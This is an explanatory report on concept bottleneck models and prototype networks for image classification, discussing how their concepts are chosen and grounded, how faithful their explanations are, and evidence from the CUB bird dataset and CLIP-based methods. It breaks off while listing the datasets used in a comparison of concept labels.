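# Where concepts come from and how faithful explanations are in concept-based image classifiers

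## What do these classifiers compute, and what would make their explanations faithful?

An image classifier assigns a photograph to one of a fixed set of classes, such as bird species. Most are deep neural networks, and the numbers inside them have no obvious meaning to people. Concept-based image classifiers are networks designed to predict through an intermediate step that people are supposed to be able to read. In a concept bottleneck model (CBM), that step is a list of scores for named properties, such as "striped chest" or "curved beak". In a prototype network, it is a list of similarities between parts of the image and patches of training photographs. The list, together with the weights that turn it into class scores, serves as the explanation of the prediction.

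Work on CBMs has grown quickly. *What's in the Bottle?* (Knab, Steinmann and colleagues, 2026) surveys more than 100 papers on them, including 2 from 2020 and 50 from 2025. More than 80% of the surveyed papers deal only with images.

### From image to class score

Both families start with a backbone, a neural network that turns the image into feature vectors (lists of numbers, typically a few hundred long). Some backbones return one vector for the whole image, and others return a grid of vectors, one per region. A single position in a vector may not correspond to anything a person could name.

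In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) wrote a CBM as f(g(x)), where g maps the image x to a list of concept scores and f maps those scores to a prediction. The backbone is part of g. The function f receives only the scores, which is the "bottleneck". For classifying bird species, they used a single linear layer as f. For their other task, grading arthritis in knee X-rays, they used a small three-layer network that took scores for ten clinical variables as input. Linear layers are by far the most common choice for f in the literature that Knab and colleagues reviewed.

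A linear layer multiplies each concept score by a weight and adds up the products. The sum for a class is its logit, and each product is that concept's contribution to the logit. The following numbers are invented, for a model with three concepts and two classes:

| Concept | Score | Weight for wren | Contribution to wren | Weight for finch | Contribution to finch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Striped chest | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.90 | 1.0 | 0.90 |
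| Curved beak | 0.8 | 2.0 | 1.60 | −1.0 | −0.80 |
| Red crown | 0.1 | −1.5 | −0.15 | 3.0 | 0.30 |
| Logit | | | 2.35 | | 0.40 |

The model predicts "wren" with a probability of about 88%, computed from the logits by softmax. An explanation would typically report the largest contribution, "curved beak, +1.60". Striped chest adds 0.90 to both the wren and finch logits, so it doesn't favor one over the other.

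Now suppose a birdwatcher sees in the photograph that the beak is straight and sets that score to 0. The wren logit falls to 0.75, the finch logit rises to 1.20, and the prediction changes to finch. Replacing a predicted concept score by hand and recomputing the prediction is called an intervention. Koh and colleagues stress that an intervention changes a value inside the model and does not imply anything about cause and effect in the world. Correcting a score for swelling can improve a prediction of arthritis even if swelling does not cause arthritis.

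A prototype network does similar arithmetic on different quantities. *This Looks Like That* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2018) proposed the original design, ProtoPNet. Its backbone turns a bird photograph into a 7-by-7 grid of feature vectors. The network also has ten prototypes for each class, each a learned vector that training eventually ties to a patch of a training image. For each prototype, the network measures the squared distance d² to every vector in the grid and converts it into a similarity, log((d² + 1)/(d² + ε)), where ε is a small constant. The similarity is large when the two vectors nearly coincide and approaches zero as they move apart. The network keeps only the highest similarity on the grid. In one of the paper's examples, a photograph of a clay-colored sparrow scores 3.954 against a prototype of that species' head and 1.447 against a prototype of a Brewer's sparrow's head.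 A linear layer then multiplies the similarities by weights and sums them into logits, so each prototype has a contribution in the same sense as a concept does.

### Where a score gets its meaning

The form f(g(x)) doesn't determine what the scores refer to. Knab and colleagues split this question into two decisions, semantics and grounding. Semantics covers which concepts the model uses and what they mean. Grounding covers how each concept becomes tied to patterns in the image, so that the model can detect it in a new photograph.

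Methods make these decisions in either order. Koh and colleagues worked top-down, starting from a list of bird attributes and training g on human labels for them. Later methods often keep that order but use models in place of people. In *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models*, Oikarinen, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) asked the language model GPT-3 for the features important for recognizing each class, and took their training signal from CLIP, a vision-language model. Bottom-up methods first search the feature vectors for recurring patterns, and a person or a language model then names them. Prototype networks fit the scheme loosely. Training supplies the grounding, which consists of a patch and a similarity to it, and whoever looks at the patch supplies the semantics.

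*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021) introduced CLIP, a model that recurs throughout this literature. CLIP was trained on 400 million pairs of images and texts from the internet. It has one encoder for images and another for text, and both produce vectors in a shared space. For each batch of N pairs, training raises the cosine similarity of the N true pairs and lowers that of the N² − N mismatched ones. Cosine similarity measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction, whatever their lengths. To score "curved beak" in a photograph, one encodes both the phrase and the photograph and computes the similarity of their vectors, which requires no labeled beaks. But CLIP's training matched whole texts to whole images, so the objective doesn't require the similarity for "curved beak" to depend on the beak.

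### The usual test: CUB

Most of the evidence on these models comes from one dataset, Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 (CUB). Wah, Branson and colleagues collected its 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species from Flickr (*The Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 Dataset*, 2011). They used an online bird identification tool to choose 312 yes-or-no attributes in 28 groups, such as belly color, which has 15 options. Each photograph has attribute labels, a box around the bird and the positions of 15 body parts. The part positions make CUB especially useful here because they let researchers check where in the image the evidence for a score lies.

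Five crowd workers marked the parts in each image, but only one judged its attributes, and Koh and colleagues found the attribute labels noisy. They reduced the 312 attributes to 112 and settled each by majority vote within a species. For example, if more than half of the crows in the data have black wings, every crow is labeled as having black wings. Most later CBM work on CUB uses this version. All photographs of a species therefore share the same concept labels, even those in which the wing is hidden. Caltech warns on the dataset's web page that its images overlap with ImageNet, on which many backbones are trained, so a backbone may already have been trained on some of the test images.

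### What faithfulness asks for

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes an explanation's plausibility, which is how convincing it is to people, from its faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the model's reasoning process. The paper is about language processing, but the distinction applies equally to images. In the paper's example, a judge receives a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation. If the explanation is plausible but unfaithful, the judge relies on reasoning the model did not use.

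Two of Jacovi and Goldberg's recommendations matter especially for concept-based classifiers. The first is to treat "inherently interpretable" as a claim that needs testing. Researchers had regarded attention weights in language models as interpretable by nature, but later studies cast doubt on this. The second is to measure how faithful a method is for a given model, task or kind of input, rather than whether it is strictly faithful. An explanation is shorter than the computation it describes, so it leaves something out, and they expect that anyone who looks for a counterexample to strict faithfulness will find one.

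Chen and colleagues say that ProtoPNet's explanations are "actually used during classification", unlike those of methods that fit an explanation to a finished network. Oikarinen and colleagues likewise say that their explanations involve no approximation. Both claims are true of the last step, where the contributions in the table above add up to 2.35. But although the +1.60 for "curved beak" is only a product of two numbers, someone who reads it will conclude that the network detected a curved beak, that it did so from the part of the image that shows the beak, and that this is why it chose the wren. That conclusion can be wrong in at least four ways even when the arithmetic is correct.

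A concept score may not measure the concept it is named after. Selvaraj, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Concept Alignment in Vision-Language Concept Bottleneck Models*, used CLIP similarities as concept scores for all 312 CUB attributes and trained a linear layer on them. The classifier identified 75.84% of the birds correctly, but the concept scores were 24.43% accurate when compared with the human attribute labels. CLIP tended to attribute the bird's main color to other body parts as well, so a score labeled as wing color could reflect the color of the whole bird.

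A score can also fit its name and still carry extra information. For example, the "curved beak" score might be near 0.81 for one curve-beaked species and near 0.86 for another. Both values mean "curved", but f can use the difference to tell the species apart. Researchers call this leakage. The concept list is incomplete when the image contains information about the class that no listed concept expresses. Training for accuracy then encourages leakage, because f can use that information to make better predictions.

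A concept score can also come from the wrong part of the image. In *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026) built a CBM in which each score comes from a single small patch, so that they could trace it back exactly. After training on the majority-vote labels, the model scored body, wing and tail concepts mostly from the head. The head identifies the species, and under those labels the species determines every concept. Such a score may agree with its label on nearly every test image, but Saralajew and colleagues point out that it still undermines interventions, because f has learned to use the score as evidence of species. When a person corrects the score after inspecting the wing, the new value describes the wing, but f still uses it as evidence of species.

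Finally, the items shown may not be enough to determine the prediction. The CBMs of Oikarinen and colleagues have 25 to 35 nonzero weights per class, and a ProtoPNet for CUB computes 2,000 similarities, far more than anyone will read, so a display can show only some of them. In the invented example, the wren's lead over the finch equals 3 × (curved beak) − 4.5 × (red crown), because striped chest cancels out. A display of the two largest contributions to the wren logit would show the beak and the chest, but with the same scores for those two and a crown score above about 0.53, the model predicts finch. The beak and crown scores together do determine the prediction, although the crown contributes only −0.15 to the wren logit. *Formal Abductive Latent Explanations for Prototype-Based Networks* (2025) applies this idea to prototype networks by defining an explanation as a set of conditions on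 the network's internal features such that every input meeting them receives the same class.

### Why a linear last layer is not enough

A simple, visible f doesn't solve these problems. Swapping the labels "striped chest" and "red crown" in the table would leave every product and sum the same, so the layer can't prevent a wrong name. It uses whatever numbers g supplies, including any extra information in them, and it operates after g has already combined evidence from across the image. Given all the scores, f determines the prediction, but this guarantees little about an explanation that displays only five of them.

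In *Aligned explanations in neural networks*, Lobet and Chiaromonte (2026) observe that ordinary neural networks, which people call black boxes, also combine learned features linearly in their final layer. In their view, an explanation must be intrinsic to the model, construct the prediction directly through simple operations, and use features that are themselves fully interpretable. A linear f can meet the first two conditions, but the third depends on g. In *FaCT*, Parchami-Araghi, Rao and colleagues (2025) likewise criticize both CBMs and prototype networks because the part that extracts the features remains uninterpretable. Their model extends the exact arithmetic back to the input, so that contributions from individual pixels add up to each concept's activation. This helps locate the evidence for a concept, but it doesn't establish that a name someone later gives the concept is correct.

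A linear layer does let us calculate exactly how a change in any score would change the logits. This is useful for debugging because we can distinguish mistakes in detecting concepts from mistakes in weighing them.

### One word, several meanings

Papers in this field use "faithful" for different properties, so two papers can each report a faithful model and have measured unrelated things. Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026), in *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, apply the word to concept scores that match the true concepts as closely as possible on the images of the task. They note that this differs from the sense common in work on leakage, and that the problems they study persist even without leakage. Selvaraj and colleagues also mean agreement with the true concepts. Moreau, Pineau Ferrand and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck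 Models*, quote Jacovi and Goldberg's definition and then require accurate detection and the absence of leakage, which leaves out the location of the evidence. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues test whether contributions add up. *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) reports "decision faithfulness", which measures whether predictions hold up when only the top concepts are kept and get worse when those concepts are removed. A model could pass that test with every concept misnamed.

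From here on, faithfulness has Jacovi and Goldberg's meaning, applied to the whole explanation, including its concept names and highlighted regions. Concept alignment means how well a score tracks the property it is named after. A single wrong score does not make an explanation unfaithful. If the detector mistakes a shadow for a stripe and f uses the resulting 0.9, then "striped chest, 0.9" is still an accurate report of what f used, even though the score is wrong. The explanation becomes unfaithful when the score regularly tracks something other than stripes.

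## What is assumed when people choose and label the concepts?

The most direct way to tie a concept score to its name is to have people choose the concepts and mark which ones each training image shows. Lampert, Nickisch and Harmeling did this for animals in 2009. They trained attribute detectors on some species, then used them to identify other species from lists of their attributes, without training photographs of those species. According to Koh and colleagues, end-to-end neural networks, which predict classes directly from pixels, soon became more accurate than such systems. In 2020, Koh and colleagues revived the idea by giving a modern network a layer with one unit per human concept.

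Training on human labels assumes that the labels are right and that the list of concepts is complete. It also assumes that each concept is visible in the images whose labels include it, and that the network can learn to detect it.

### Independent, sequential and joint training

Each training image x has concept labels c and a class label y, so there are two kinds of error to reduce. The concept loss measures how far the scores g(x) are from c, and the task loss measures how far the prediction f(g(x)) is from y. Koh and colleagues compared three ways of combining the two losses.

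In independent training, g learns to predict the concept labels from the image, while f learns to predict the class from the human labels themselves. Only at test time does f receive scores from g. In sequential training, g learns in the same way, but f then learns from g's scores and can adapt to g's mistakes. Joint training adjusts both at once to minimize a single sum:

task loss + λ × (concept losses added over all concepts)

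The constant λ sets how much weight training gives to matching the concept labels. With λ near zero, training barely uses the concept labels, and the network becomes an ordinary classifier. With a very large λ, joint training approaches sequential training. At values in between, the task loss also changes g, so the scores can include class information that the concept labels don't contain.

Koh and colleagues ran experiments on the CUB bird images, with 112 attributes as concepts, and on 36,369 records of knee X-rays from 4,172 patients. The ordinary network was trained without a concept loss, so they measured its concept errors by fitting linear models afterwards to predict the concepts from its features.

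| Training | Species error | Bird concept error | Arthritis grade error | X-ray concept error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 24.0% | 3.4% | 0.435 | 0.529 |
| Sequential | 24.3% | 3.4% | 0.418 | 0.527 |
| Joint | 19.9% | 3.1% | 0.418 | 0.543 |
| Ordinary network | 17.5% | 9.3% | 0.441 | 0.680 |

The X-ray figures are root-mean-square errors. The grade runs from 0 to 3, and the X-ray concepts are in units of their standard deviation.

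On the X-rays, the bottleneck did not reduce accuracy, and a sequential model trained on about a quarter of the data matched the ordinary network trained on all of it. The ten concepts suit this task by design, because radiologists use them to assign the grade. On the birds, joint training came within 2.4 percentage points of the ordinary network, and the other two regimes fell 6 to 7 points short. With 112 concepts, a concept error of 3.4% amounts to almost four wrong scores per photograph.

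Koh and colleagues also pasted the birds onto new backgrounds, giving each species its own type of scene in training and shuffling the scenes at test time. The ordinary network then misidentified 62.7% of the birds, while the bottleneck models misidentified 48% to 50%. Many species share each concept, so in training each concept appeared against many backgrounds and was less strongly linked to any one of them. The bottleneck models' concept errors were still about 7%, twice those on the original photographs.

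### Correcting the scores by hand

Koh and colleagues simulated an expert's interventions by replacing predicted concept scores with the dataset's labels. On the X-rays, correcting two concepts lowered the grade error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. With all ten corrected, the independent model did best because its f had been trained on concept labels. A joint model with λ = 0.01 got slightly worse when corrected because its scores had drifted away from the concepts.

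Replacing the three-layer f with a linear layer, the usual choice in later CBMs, made interventions on the X-rays less effective for reasons that remain unexplained, although accuracy before any intervention was similar.

On CUB, Koh and colleagues simulated an expert who corrected a whole group of concepts with each query, such as all the wing colors. They marked concepts as absent if the relevant part of the bird was out of view. Accuracy improved substantially only after the expert corrected several groups, which they chose in random order. They call these results optimistic because the simulated expert never errs and takes each value from the species' label, even if the individual bird differs.

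### Labels that depend only on the species

Some of the noise that the majority vote was meant to remove came from similar options. One crowd worker might call a belly red while another called it rufous, a reddish brown. After the vote, Koh and colleagues kept the attributes that were present in at least ten species. They acknowledge that the voted labels can be wrong when a part is hidden or when the sexes or ages of a species look different. For example, if most photographs of a species show the male, the female is labeled with the male's colors.

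Saralajew and colleagues found that the voted labels match what the annotator recorded for the individual photograph in about 82% of image–concept pairs. Agreement rises only to about 84% among the pairs that annotators marked as certain, which are about 55% of the total.

A network that recognizes the species can therefore get every concept label right without looking for any of the concepts, by using the equivalent of a table of each species' attributes. A detector that reported what the annotators saw would match the voted labels about 82% of the time, but standard CBMs match them about 95% of the time or more. Saralajew and colleagues conclude that scores so far above 82% must draw on cues to the species. The exact threshold is uncertain because some of the annotators' disagreement with the voted labels comes from mistakes, and a detector more accurate than the annotators could legitimately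 exceed 82%. But mistakes alone probably don't explain the disagreement, because agreement rises little with the annotators' certainty.

The voted labels also make interventions seem more effective than they are. Park, Mun and colleagues (2025), in *An Analysis of Concept Bottleneck Models*, followed Koh and colleagues' set-up on CUB and found that correcting every concept raised accuracy from 74.3% to 99.8%. But someone who fills in all 112 voted labels has in effect told the model the species. When Saralajew and colleagues trained classifiers on the annotators' labels for each photograph, the best one identified only 37.5% of the birds. An expert describing a single photograph would probably do better than that, since those labels come from one crowd worker each, but could not be expected to reach 99.8%.

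The X-ray labels are assigned to individual knees, but some also follow from the diagnosis. Radiologists assessed most concepts only in patients who had at least grade 2 arthritis in one knee at some point in the study. Koh and colleagues, following earlier work, set the missing values to zero for everyone else. Two radiologists graded each X-ray, with a procedure for settling some disagreements, but a single reader judged most of the concepts.

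### What a missing concept does

Completeness has an exact definition. Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, writes it as

I(Y; X | C) ≈ 0,

where Y is the class, X the image and C the true concept values. The left side is the conditional mutual information, and it equals H(Y | C) − H(Y | X, C). Here H is the uncertainty about the class that remains once one knows what stands after the bar. Strict completeness means that the difference is exactly zero, so that someone who already knows the concepts learns nothing more about the class by looking at the image.

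Suppose that four species are equally common and that the concept list contains only "striped chest" and "curved beak":

| Species | Striped chest | Curved beak | Red crown (not on the list) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | yes | no |
| B | yes | no | no |
| C | no | no | yes |
| D | no | no | no |

The two listed concepts identify species A and B, but species C and D have the same values for both concepts. f therefore can't distinguish C from D, and accuracy can't exceed 75% even with perfect detectors. For half of the birds, the concepts leave one bit of uncertainty about the species, and for the other half they leave none, so H(Y | C) is half a bit. The photograph shows the crown, which distinguishes C from D, so H(Y | X, C) is zero and the list is half a bit short of complete. Interventions don't help here because every concept score is already correct. Adding "red crown" makes the list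 complete.

On CUB, completeness depends on the labels as well as on the list of concepts. Espinosa Zarlenga points out that with voted labels the 112 concepts are complete by construction, because each species has its own profile. With labels for individual photographs, the same concepts support 37.5% accuracy, while an ordinary network gets over 80% from the images. Those labels therefore omit much of the information about the species, whether because the list lacks a concept or because the annotator misjudged one.

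Espinosa Zarlenga also shortened the list, keeping 7 of the 28 attribute groups, or 22 concepts. An independently trained CBM then identified 47.6% of the birds. A model with the same 22 concepts plus 500 unnamed units reached 73.3%, so the images contained plenty of useful information that the list left out. Espinosa Zarlenga considers incomplete lists normal outside benchmarks, because labels are expensive and nobody can name every relevant concept in advance.

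### Concepts that are harder to learn than the class

Explaining "bedroom" by "bed" suggests that the network first detects a bed and then infers the room. That order is doubtful if beds are harder to detect than bedrooms. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) tested whether concepts are harder to detect than the classes they explain. They used average precision, which measures how well a detector ranks images that contain something above those that don't, and normalized it so that rare and common concepts are comparable. For CUB, the median normalized score was 2.3% for concepts and 65.9% for bird species. For a classifier of indoor and outdoor scenes, one explanation of "bathroom" used toilet, shower, countertop, bathtub and screen door, all of which were harder to learn than "bathroom".

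The comparison isn't quite even, because the concept detectors were linear models on fixed features from a network trained on ImageNet, while the class figures came from the classifiers under study. Training the detectors more thoroughly would probably have narrowed the gap. Koh and colleagues trained their whole network and got a concept error of 3.4%, but they used voted labels, which a network can predict from anything that identifies the species. Their low error therefore doesn't show that a network can learn "striped wing" from the wings themselves.

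### The choice of images

An explanation also depends on which collection of photographs people labeled. Ramaswamy and colleagues explained the same scene classifier once with concept labels from ADE20k and once with labels from Pascal. Each time, they fitted a linear model to predict the classifier's output from the labeled concepts and read off the concepts with the largest weights. For "hockey arena", the top concepts included grandstand, goal and ice rink with ADE20k, and plaything and road with Pascal.

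Ramaswamy and colleagues found similar differences with two other methods. One names individual units of a network after the concept that activates them most, and 60 of 123 units received very different names when ADE20k was used instead of Pascal. Unit 239, for example, was named "pool table" with ADE20k and "horse" with Pascal. The other method finds a direction in the network's feature space for each concept. Across 32 concepts, the two directions found for the same concept had an average cosine similarity of only 0.078, although each detected the concept reasonably well in the collection used to find it. Ramaswamy and colleagues suspect that the results differ because the collections contain different things. Dogs, for example, appear in 12.0% of the images in Pascal and 0.5% of those in ADE20k.

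Some methods explain a network that has already been trained, so changing the example images for a concept changes only the explanation. In a concept bottleneck model (CBM), the concept detectors are part of the classifier, so training them on different images could also change its predictions. Two detectors labeled "dog" can both do well on their own test images and still respond to different things in other images.

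### How many concepts people will read

A longer list of concepts is more likely to be complete but harder to read. Ramaswamy and colleagues asked 125 crowd workers to mark the concepts present in photographs and then guess the model's prediction from an explanation based on those concepts.

| Concepts in the explanation | Share of present concepts recognized | Median time per image |
|---|---|---|
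| 8 | 71.7% | 17.4 seconds |
| 16 | 61.0% | 27.5 seconds |
| 32 | 56.8% | 46.2 seconds |

Participants picked the correct prediction from four options about 64% of the time, regardless of the number of concepts. A comparison group that saw only example images for each class was right 60.0% of the time. Most participants (82%) preferred explanations with 8, 16 or 32 concepts, and 6% preferred 64. Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend using fewer than 32, but the usual CUB models have 112. Espinosa Zarlenga's list of 22 would meet the recommendation but lose accuracy, as described above. A linear f with few nonzero weights reduces the conflict between short explanations and accuracy, because each class can have a short explanation even if the whole list is long.

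Even with only eight concepts to check, people missed more than a quarter of those present, so they may also miss concepts when they label images or intervene on a model's predictions.

### Errors in the labels

Park and colleagues made the first systematic study of what wrong concept labels do to a CBM. They flipped each training label at random with a fixed probability and retrained the model. On CUB the effect was severe:

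| Labels flipped | Concept accuracy | Species accuracy | Species accuracy with every concept corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 96.5% | 74.3% | 99.8% |
| 20% | 91.6% | 50.4% | 95.7% |
| 40% | 85.4% | 4.0% | 53.1% |

The last column helps show whether the loss comes from the detectors or from f. With 20% of the labels flipped, f still classifies well if it receives correct concepts, so most of the loss comes from the detectors. With 40% flipped, f has also learned poor weights, which no correction at test time can repair. Much of this does not show up in concept accuracy, because most concepts are absent from most birds and a detector can score well by usually predicting "absent".

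The losses were also uneven. About 23% of the concepts lost more accuracy than average, and at 40% noise their accuracy was 39.6%, against 98.6% for the rest. For 189 of the 200 species, the five concepts with the most influence on the prediction all belonged to this group. For those species, an explanation that shows the top five would therefore consist of the least reliable scores. Park and colleagues suggest that these concepts are more ambiguous, and that random label flips overwhelm the signal for concepts with few positive examples.

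Changes to training help to varying degrees. Park and colleagues used sharpness-aware minimization, which looks for parameters whose loss stays low when the parameters change slightly. It raised species accuracy from 50.4% to 54.2% at 20% noise, but only from 4.0% to 5.0% at 40%. *Addressing Concept Mislabeling in Concept Bottleneck Models Through Preference Optimization* (Penaloza, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) replaces the usual concept loss with one based on preference optimization. When labels were flipped at random, models trained this way kept more of their accuracy than standard ones, and in some cases 40% noise barely affected them.

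Both studies simulate independent errors, but real annotators often make the same mistakes. A vote over dozens of photographs per species would remove nearly all independent flips at a rate of 20%, but it would not remove a mistake that most annotators make, such as calling a rufous belly red. Some concepts may not have a right label. Espinosa Zarlenga mentions "moist" and "mostly horizontal components" as ambiguous attributes in a dataset of scenes.

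### How common human labels still are

The survey by Knab and colleagues includes a table of 108 methods and how each one ties its concepts to images. By a count of its entries, 45 use labels supplied with the dataset, alone or with another source. Dataset labels were used by 8 of the 10 methods published up to 2022, but by only 16 of the 49 published in 2025. Of the 2025 methods, 28 use a vision-language model to tie concepts to images. Knab and colleagues attribute the shift mainly to the expert effort that labeling takes, and caution that it may only replace a dependence on annotations with one on suitable pretrained models.

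## What is assumed when a language model proposes the concepts and a vision-language model detects them?

In many recent CBMs, a language model writes the list of concepts and a vision-language model (VLM), such as CLIP, scores each image for each concept.

Using a language model to propose concepts and a vision-language model to detect them assumes that what texts say about a class is true of each photograph and visible in it. A language model may list "red crown" for a woodpecker species in which only the male has one, though half of the photographs may show females. The method also assumes that the vision-language model recognizes the phrase, and that its score measures whether the property is present in the image. CLIP might score "red crown" highly for a woodpecker whose head is out of view because texts about woodpeckers often mention red crowns, in which case the score would measure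 how strongly the phrase is associated with the class.

### Concept directions from other images or from text

One way to avoid labeling the training images with concepts is to use other images that already have concept labels. In *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou (2022) kept the backbone of a trained image classifier unchanged. For each concept, they ran 50 images with the concept and 50 without it through the backbone and fitted a linear boundary between the two groups of feature vectors. The vector c perpendicular to the boundary represents the concept. A new image with feature vector z gets the concept score z·c / ‖c‖², which grows as z extends further in the direction of c. A sparse linear layer, in which many weights are zero, turns the scores into logits.

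The 100 images can come from a different dataset. For everyday objects, Yuksekgonul and colleagues used 170 concepts from Broden, a collection with labels for objects, settings and textures. For skin lesions, they took eight concepts from a dermatology dataset. With those eight, the model separated malignant from benign lesions almost as well as the original network did, with an area under the ROC curve of 0.947 against 0.963. (This area is the chance that a model ranks a random malignant lesion above a random benign one.)

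People still supply the vocabulary and the labels here, but the method assumes that a direction fitted on one set of photographs identifies the same property in another. This is doubtful because Ramaswamy and colleagues found that two datasets gave almost unrelated directions for the same concept.

Yuksekgonul and colleagues also built a version that needs no labeled images. They passed a phrase such as "stripes" through CLIP's text encoder and used the resulting vector as the concept's direction. This works only if the backbone is CLIP's image encoder. The phrases came from ConceptNet, a graph of everyday facts such as "a cat has whiskers."

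On CIFAR-100, a dataset of small photographs in 100 classes, accuracy was 52.0% with the Broden concepts, 60.0% with the CLIP concepts and 70.1% for the original network. Some of the gain may come from using more concepts, 527 instead of 170. A variant with a direct path from the features to the classes recovers most of the remaining loss, but bypasses the concepts to do so. Yuksekgonul and colleagues caution that CLIP is less reliable on specialist concepts such as "blue whitish veils", which dermatologists look for when they suspect melanoma.

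### A list from GPT-3 and targets from CLIP

Oikarinen and colleagues found that GPT-3 produced better vocabularies than ConceptNet. For their Label-free CBM, they asked it for the most important features for recognizing each class, the things most commonly seen around it, and its superclasses. For the birds, they used only the question about features. They ran every prompt twice, pooled the answers and removed phrases that

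- were longer than 30 characters;
- were too similar to a class name, since "this is a cat because it is a cat" explains nothing;
- nearly duplicated another phrase on the list;
- did not match any training images strongly, according to CLIP.

CLIP then replaces the annotators. Oikarinen and colleagues used it to compute the similarity between every training image and every phrase. They then trained one linear unit per phrase, on top of a backbone of their choice, to reproduce that phrase's similarities across the images. To compare the unit's outputs with CLIP's similarities, they rescaled each set to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, cubed every value and took the cosine similarity. After cubing, an image two standard deviations above the mean counts eight times as much as an image one standard deviation above it, so the comparison depends mostly on the images that fit the phrase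 best.

A last filter drops every unit whose similarity to its target is below 0.45 on held-out images. Oikarinen and colleagues describe this as a way to make sure the concepts are truthful, but it compares each unit only with CLIP. If CLIP scores "red crown" by recognizing woodpeckers, a unit that does the same will pass.

The rescaling also makes each score relative to the average over the training images, which becomes 0. In one of the paper's examples, a photograph of a strainer scored 2.70 for "a hat", and the model predicted "poke bonnet". Setting the score to 0 corrected the prediction, but a score of 0 doesn't mean that there is no hat.

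With 4,505 concepts and a sparse last layer, the model classified 71.95% of ImageNet's test photographs correctly, against 76.13% for the original network. No earlier CBM had worked at that scale. But accuracy was a poor guide to the quality of the vocabulary. On CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, removing all the filters raised accuracy from 86.26% to 86.56%.

For specialist fields such as medicine, where CLIP may do poorly, Oikarinen and colleagues recommend using human labels if they exist. Others have adapted the method to use specialist models. For chest X-rays, *Causally Reliable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) takes concepts from GPT-4o and computes their similarities to images with a version of CLIP pretrained on medical images. It then splits each concept's similarities into two clusters, labelled "present" and "absent". This clustering always yields two groups, even if the concept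 is present in every image or in none.

### Choosing phrases that separate the classes

Yang, Panagopoulou and colleagues (2022), in *Language in a Bottle*, generated far more text than they needed and treated the choice of phrases as an optimization problem. In their method, LaBo, GPT-3 writes 500 sentences about each class, and a smaller language model splits them into short phrases. For each class, LaBo then looks for the 50 phrases that maximize

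α × (discriminability of the chosen phrases) + β × (coverage of all the candidates),

where α and β are weights. Coverage takes each candidate phrase, finds the chosen phrase most similar to it, and adds up those similarities. It is high when the chosen phrases are varied enough to represent the whole pool.

LaBo measures a phrase's discriminability by how its CLIP similarity varies between classes. It averages the similarity between the phrase and the training images of each class, then rescales the averages so that they add up to 1 over all the classes. Discriminability is the sum of p log p over the classes, where p is each class's share. With four classes, a phrase with shares of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 gets −0.94, and a phrase with equal shares gets −1.39, so the phrase that CLIP ties mostly to a single class scores higher. LaBo adds phrases one at a time, always taking the one that raises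 the total most.

LaBo scores each concept by the similarity between the CLIP vectors of the image and the concept phrase, without training concept detectors. A linear layer then predicts the class from these scores. Averaged over 11 datasets, LaBo was 85.72% accurate with all the training data, compared with 87.38% for a linear classifier on the same CLIP features. With one training image per class, LaBo was 63.35% accurate, compared with 51.69% for the linear classifier.

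The objective rewards any phrase associated with a class, whatever the reason for the association. One of the three most heavily weighted phrases for the arctic tern was "breeds in greenland, iceland, and northern russia", which a photograph of a tern cannot show. For the Barberton daisy, the top three included the scientific name of the dandelion and the fact that the daisy is named after a city.

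Yang and colleagues had crowd workers check the most heavily weighted phrases for a sample of classes in each dataset. The workers judged that a phrase fitted, on average, 24.0% of ten images of the class, but only 14.1% of the ten images that CLIP matched most closely to the phrase. These figures are low partly because 10.2% of the phrases contained words the workers didn't know, and because the tiny CIFAR images are hard to judge. Even so, the results are evidence against the assumption that text about a class holds for a particular image of that class, and stronger evidence against the assumption that CLIP recognizes the phrase.

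Choosing randomly from the same candidates instead of using the optimization raised the share for CLIP's best matches from 14.1% to 22.5%. Accuracy with all the training data fell only slightly, from 85.71% to 85.06%. Yang and colleagues suggest that the optimization favors more specific phrases, which CLIP has more trouble matching to images. ImageNet was an exception, where the optimized phrases did better on both of the workers' tests.

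### Asking a detector for a box

Srivastava, Yan and Weng (2024), in *VLG-CBM*, replaced similarities with yes-or-no labels. They built the vocabulary the same way as Label-free CBM, then passed the phrases to Grounding DINO, an object detector that accepts text. It returns boxes around the parts of the image that match a phrase, each with a confidence score. A concept counts as present if the score of at least one of its boxes exceeds a threshold. The concept detectors then learn from these labels as they would from human ones.

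The boxes also provide extra training images. Srivastava and colleagues cropped photographs to a single box and labeled each crop with only that box's concept, to train the network to recognize the concept from the region itself.

They dropped every concept that never received a box, to remove non-visual phrases such as "loud music". But Debole, Barbiero and colleagues (2026), in *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?*, found "a loud, melodious song" and "a trackpad or mouse" in the filtered vocabulary for CUB. Grounding DINO must have drawn a box above the confidence threshold for the song phrase in at least one photograph of a bird. A box therefore shows that some region scored above the threshold for the phrase, but the region may not show the property.

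The class also influences the labels directly, because Srivastava and colleagues queried the detector only about the concepts that the language model had listed for the image's own class. If the list for the wren includes "striped chest" and the list for the finch doesn't, a finch with a striped chest gets the label "absent" for that concept, however clear the stripes are. Unlike the majority-vote labels on CUB, these labels can still differ between two photographs of the same species, for instance when a wing is hidden.

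### Comparing the labels with people's

Most papers on these methods report how accurately they classify images and say less about whether the concepts are right. Debole and colleagues set out to measure the concepts. They gave every method the human concept list for each dataset, which takes the language model out of the comparison and leaves only the VLM's detection to test. They used three datasets:

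- Shapes3d, rendered scenes with one object, has 42 concepts such as "green wall", and the task is to say whether the object is a red pill.
- CelebA, photographs of celebrities, has 39 concepts such as "wearing lipstick", and the task is to predict the person's gender.
- CUB has the usual 112 concepts and 200 species.

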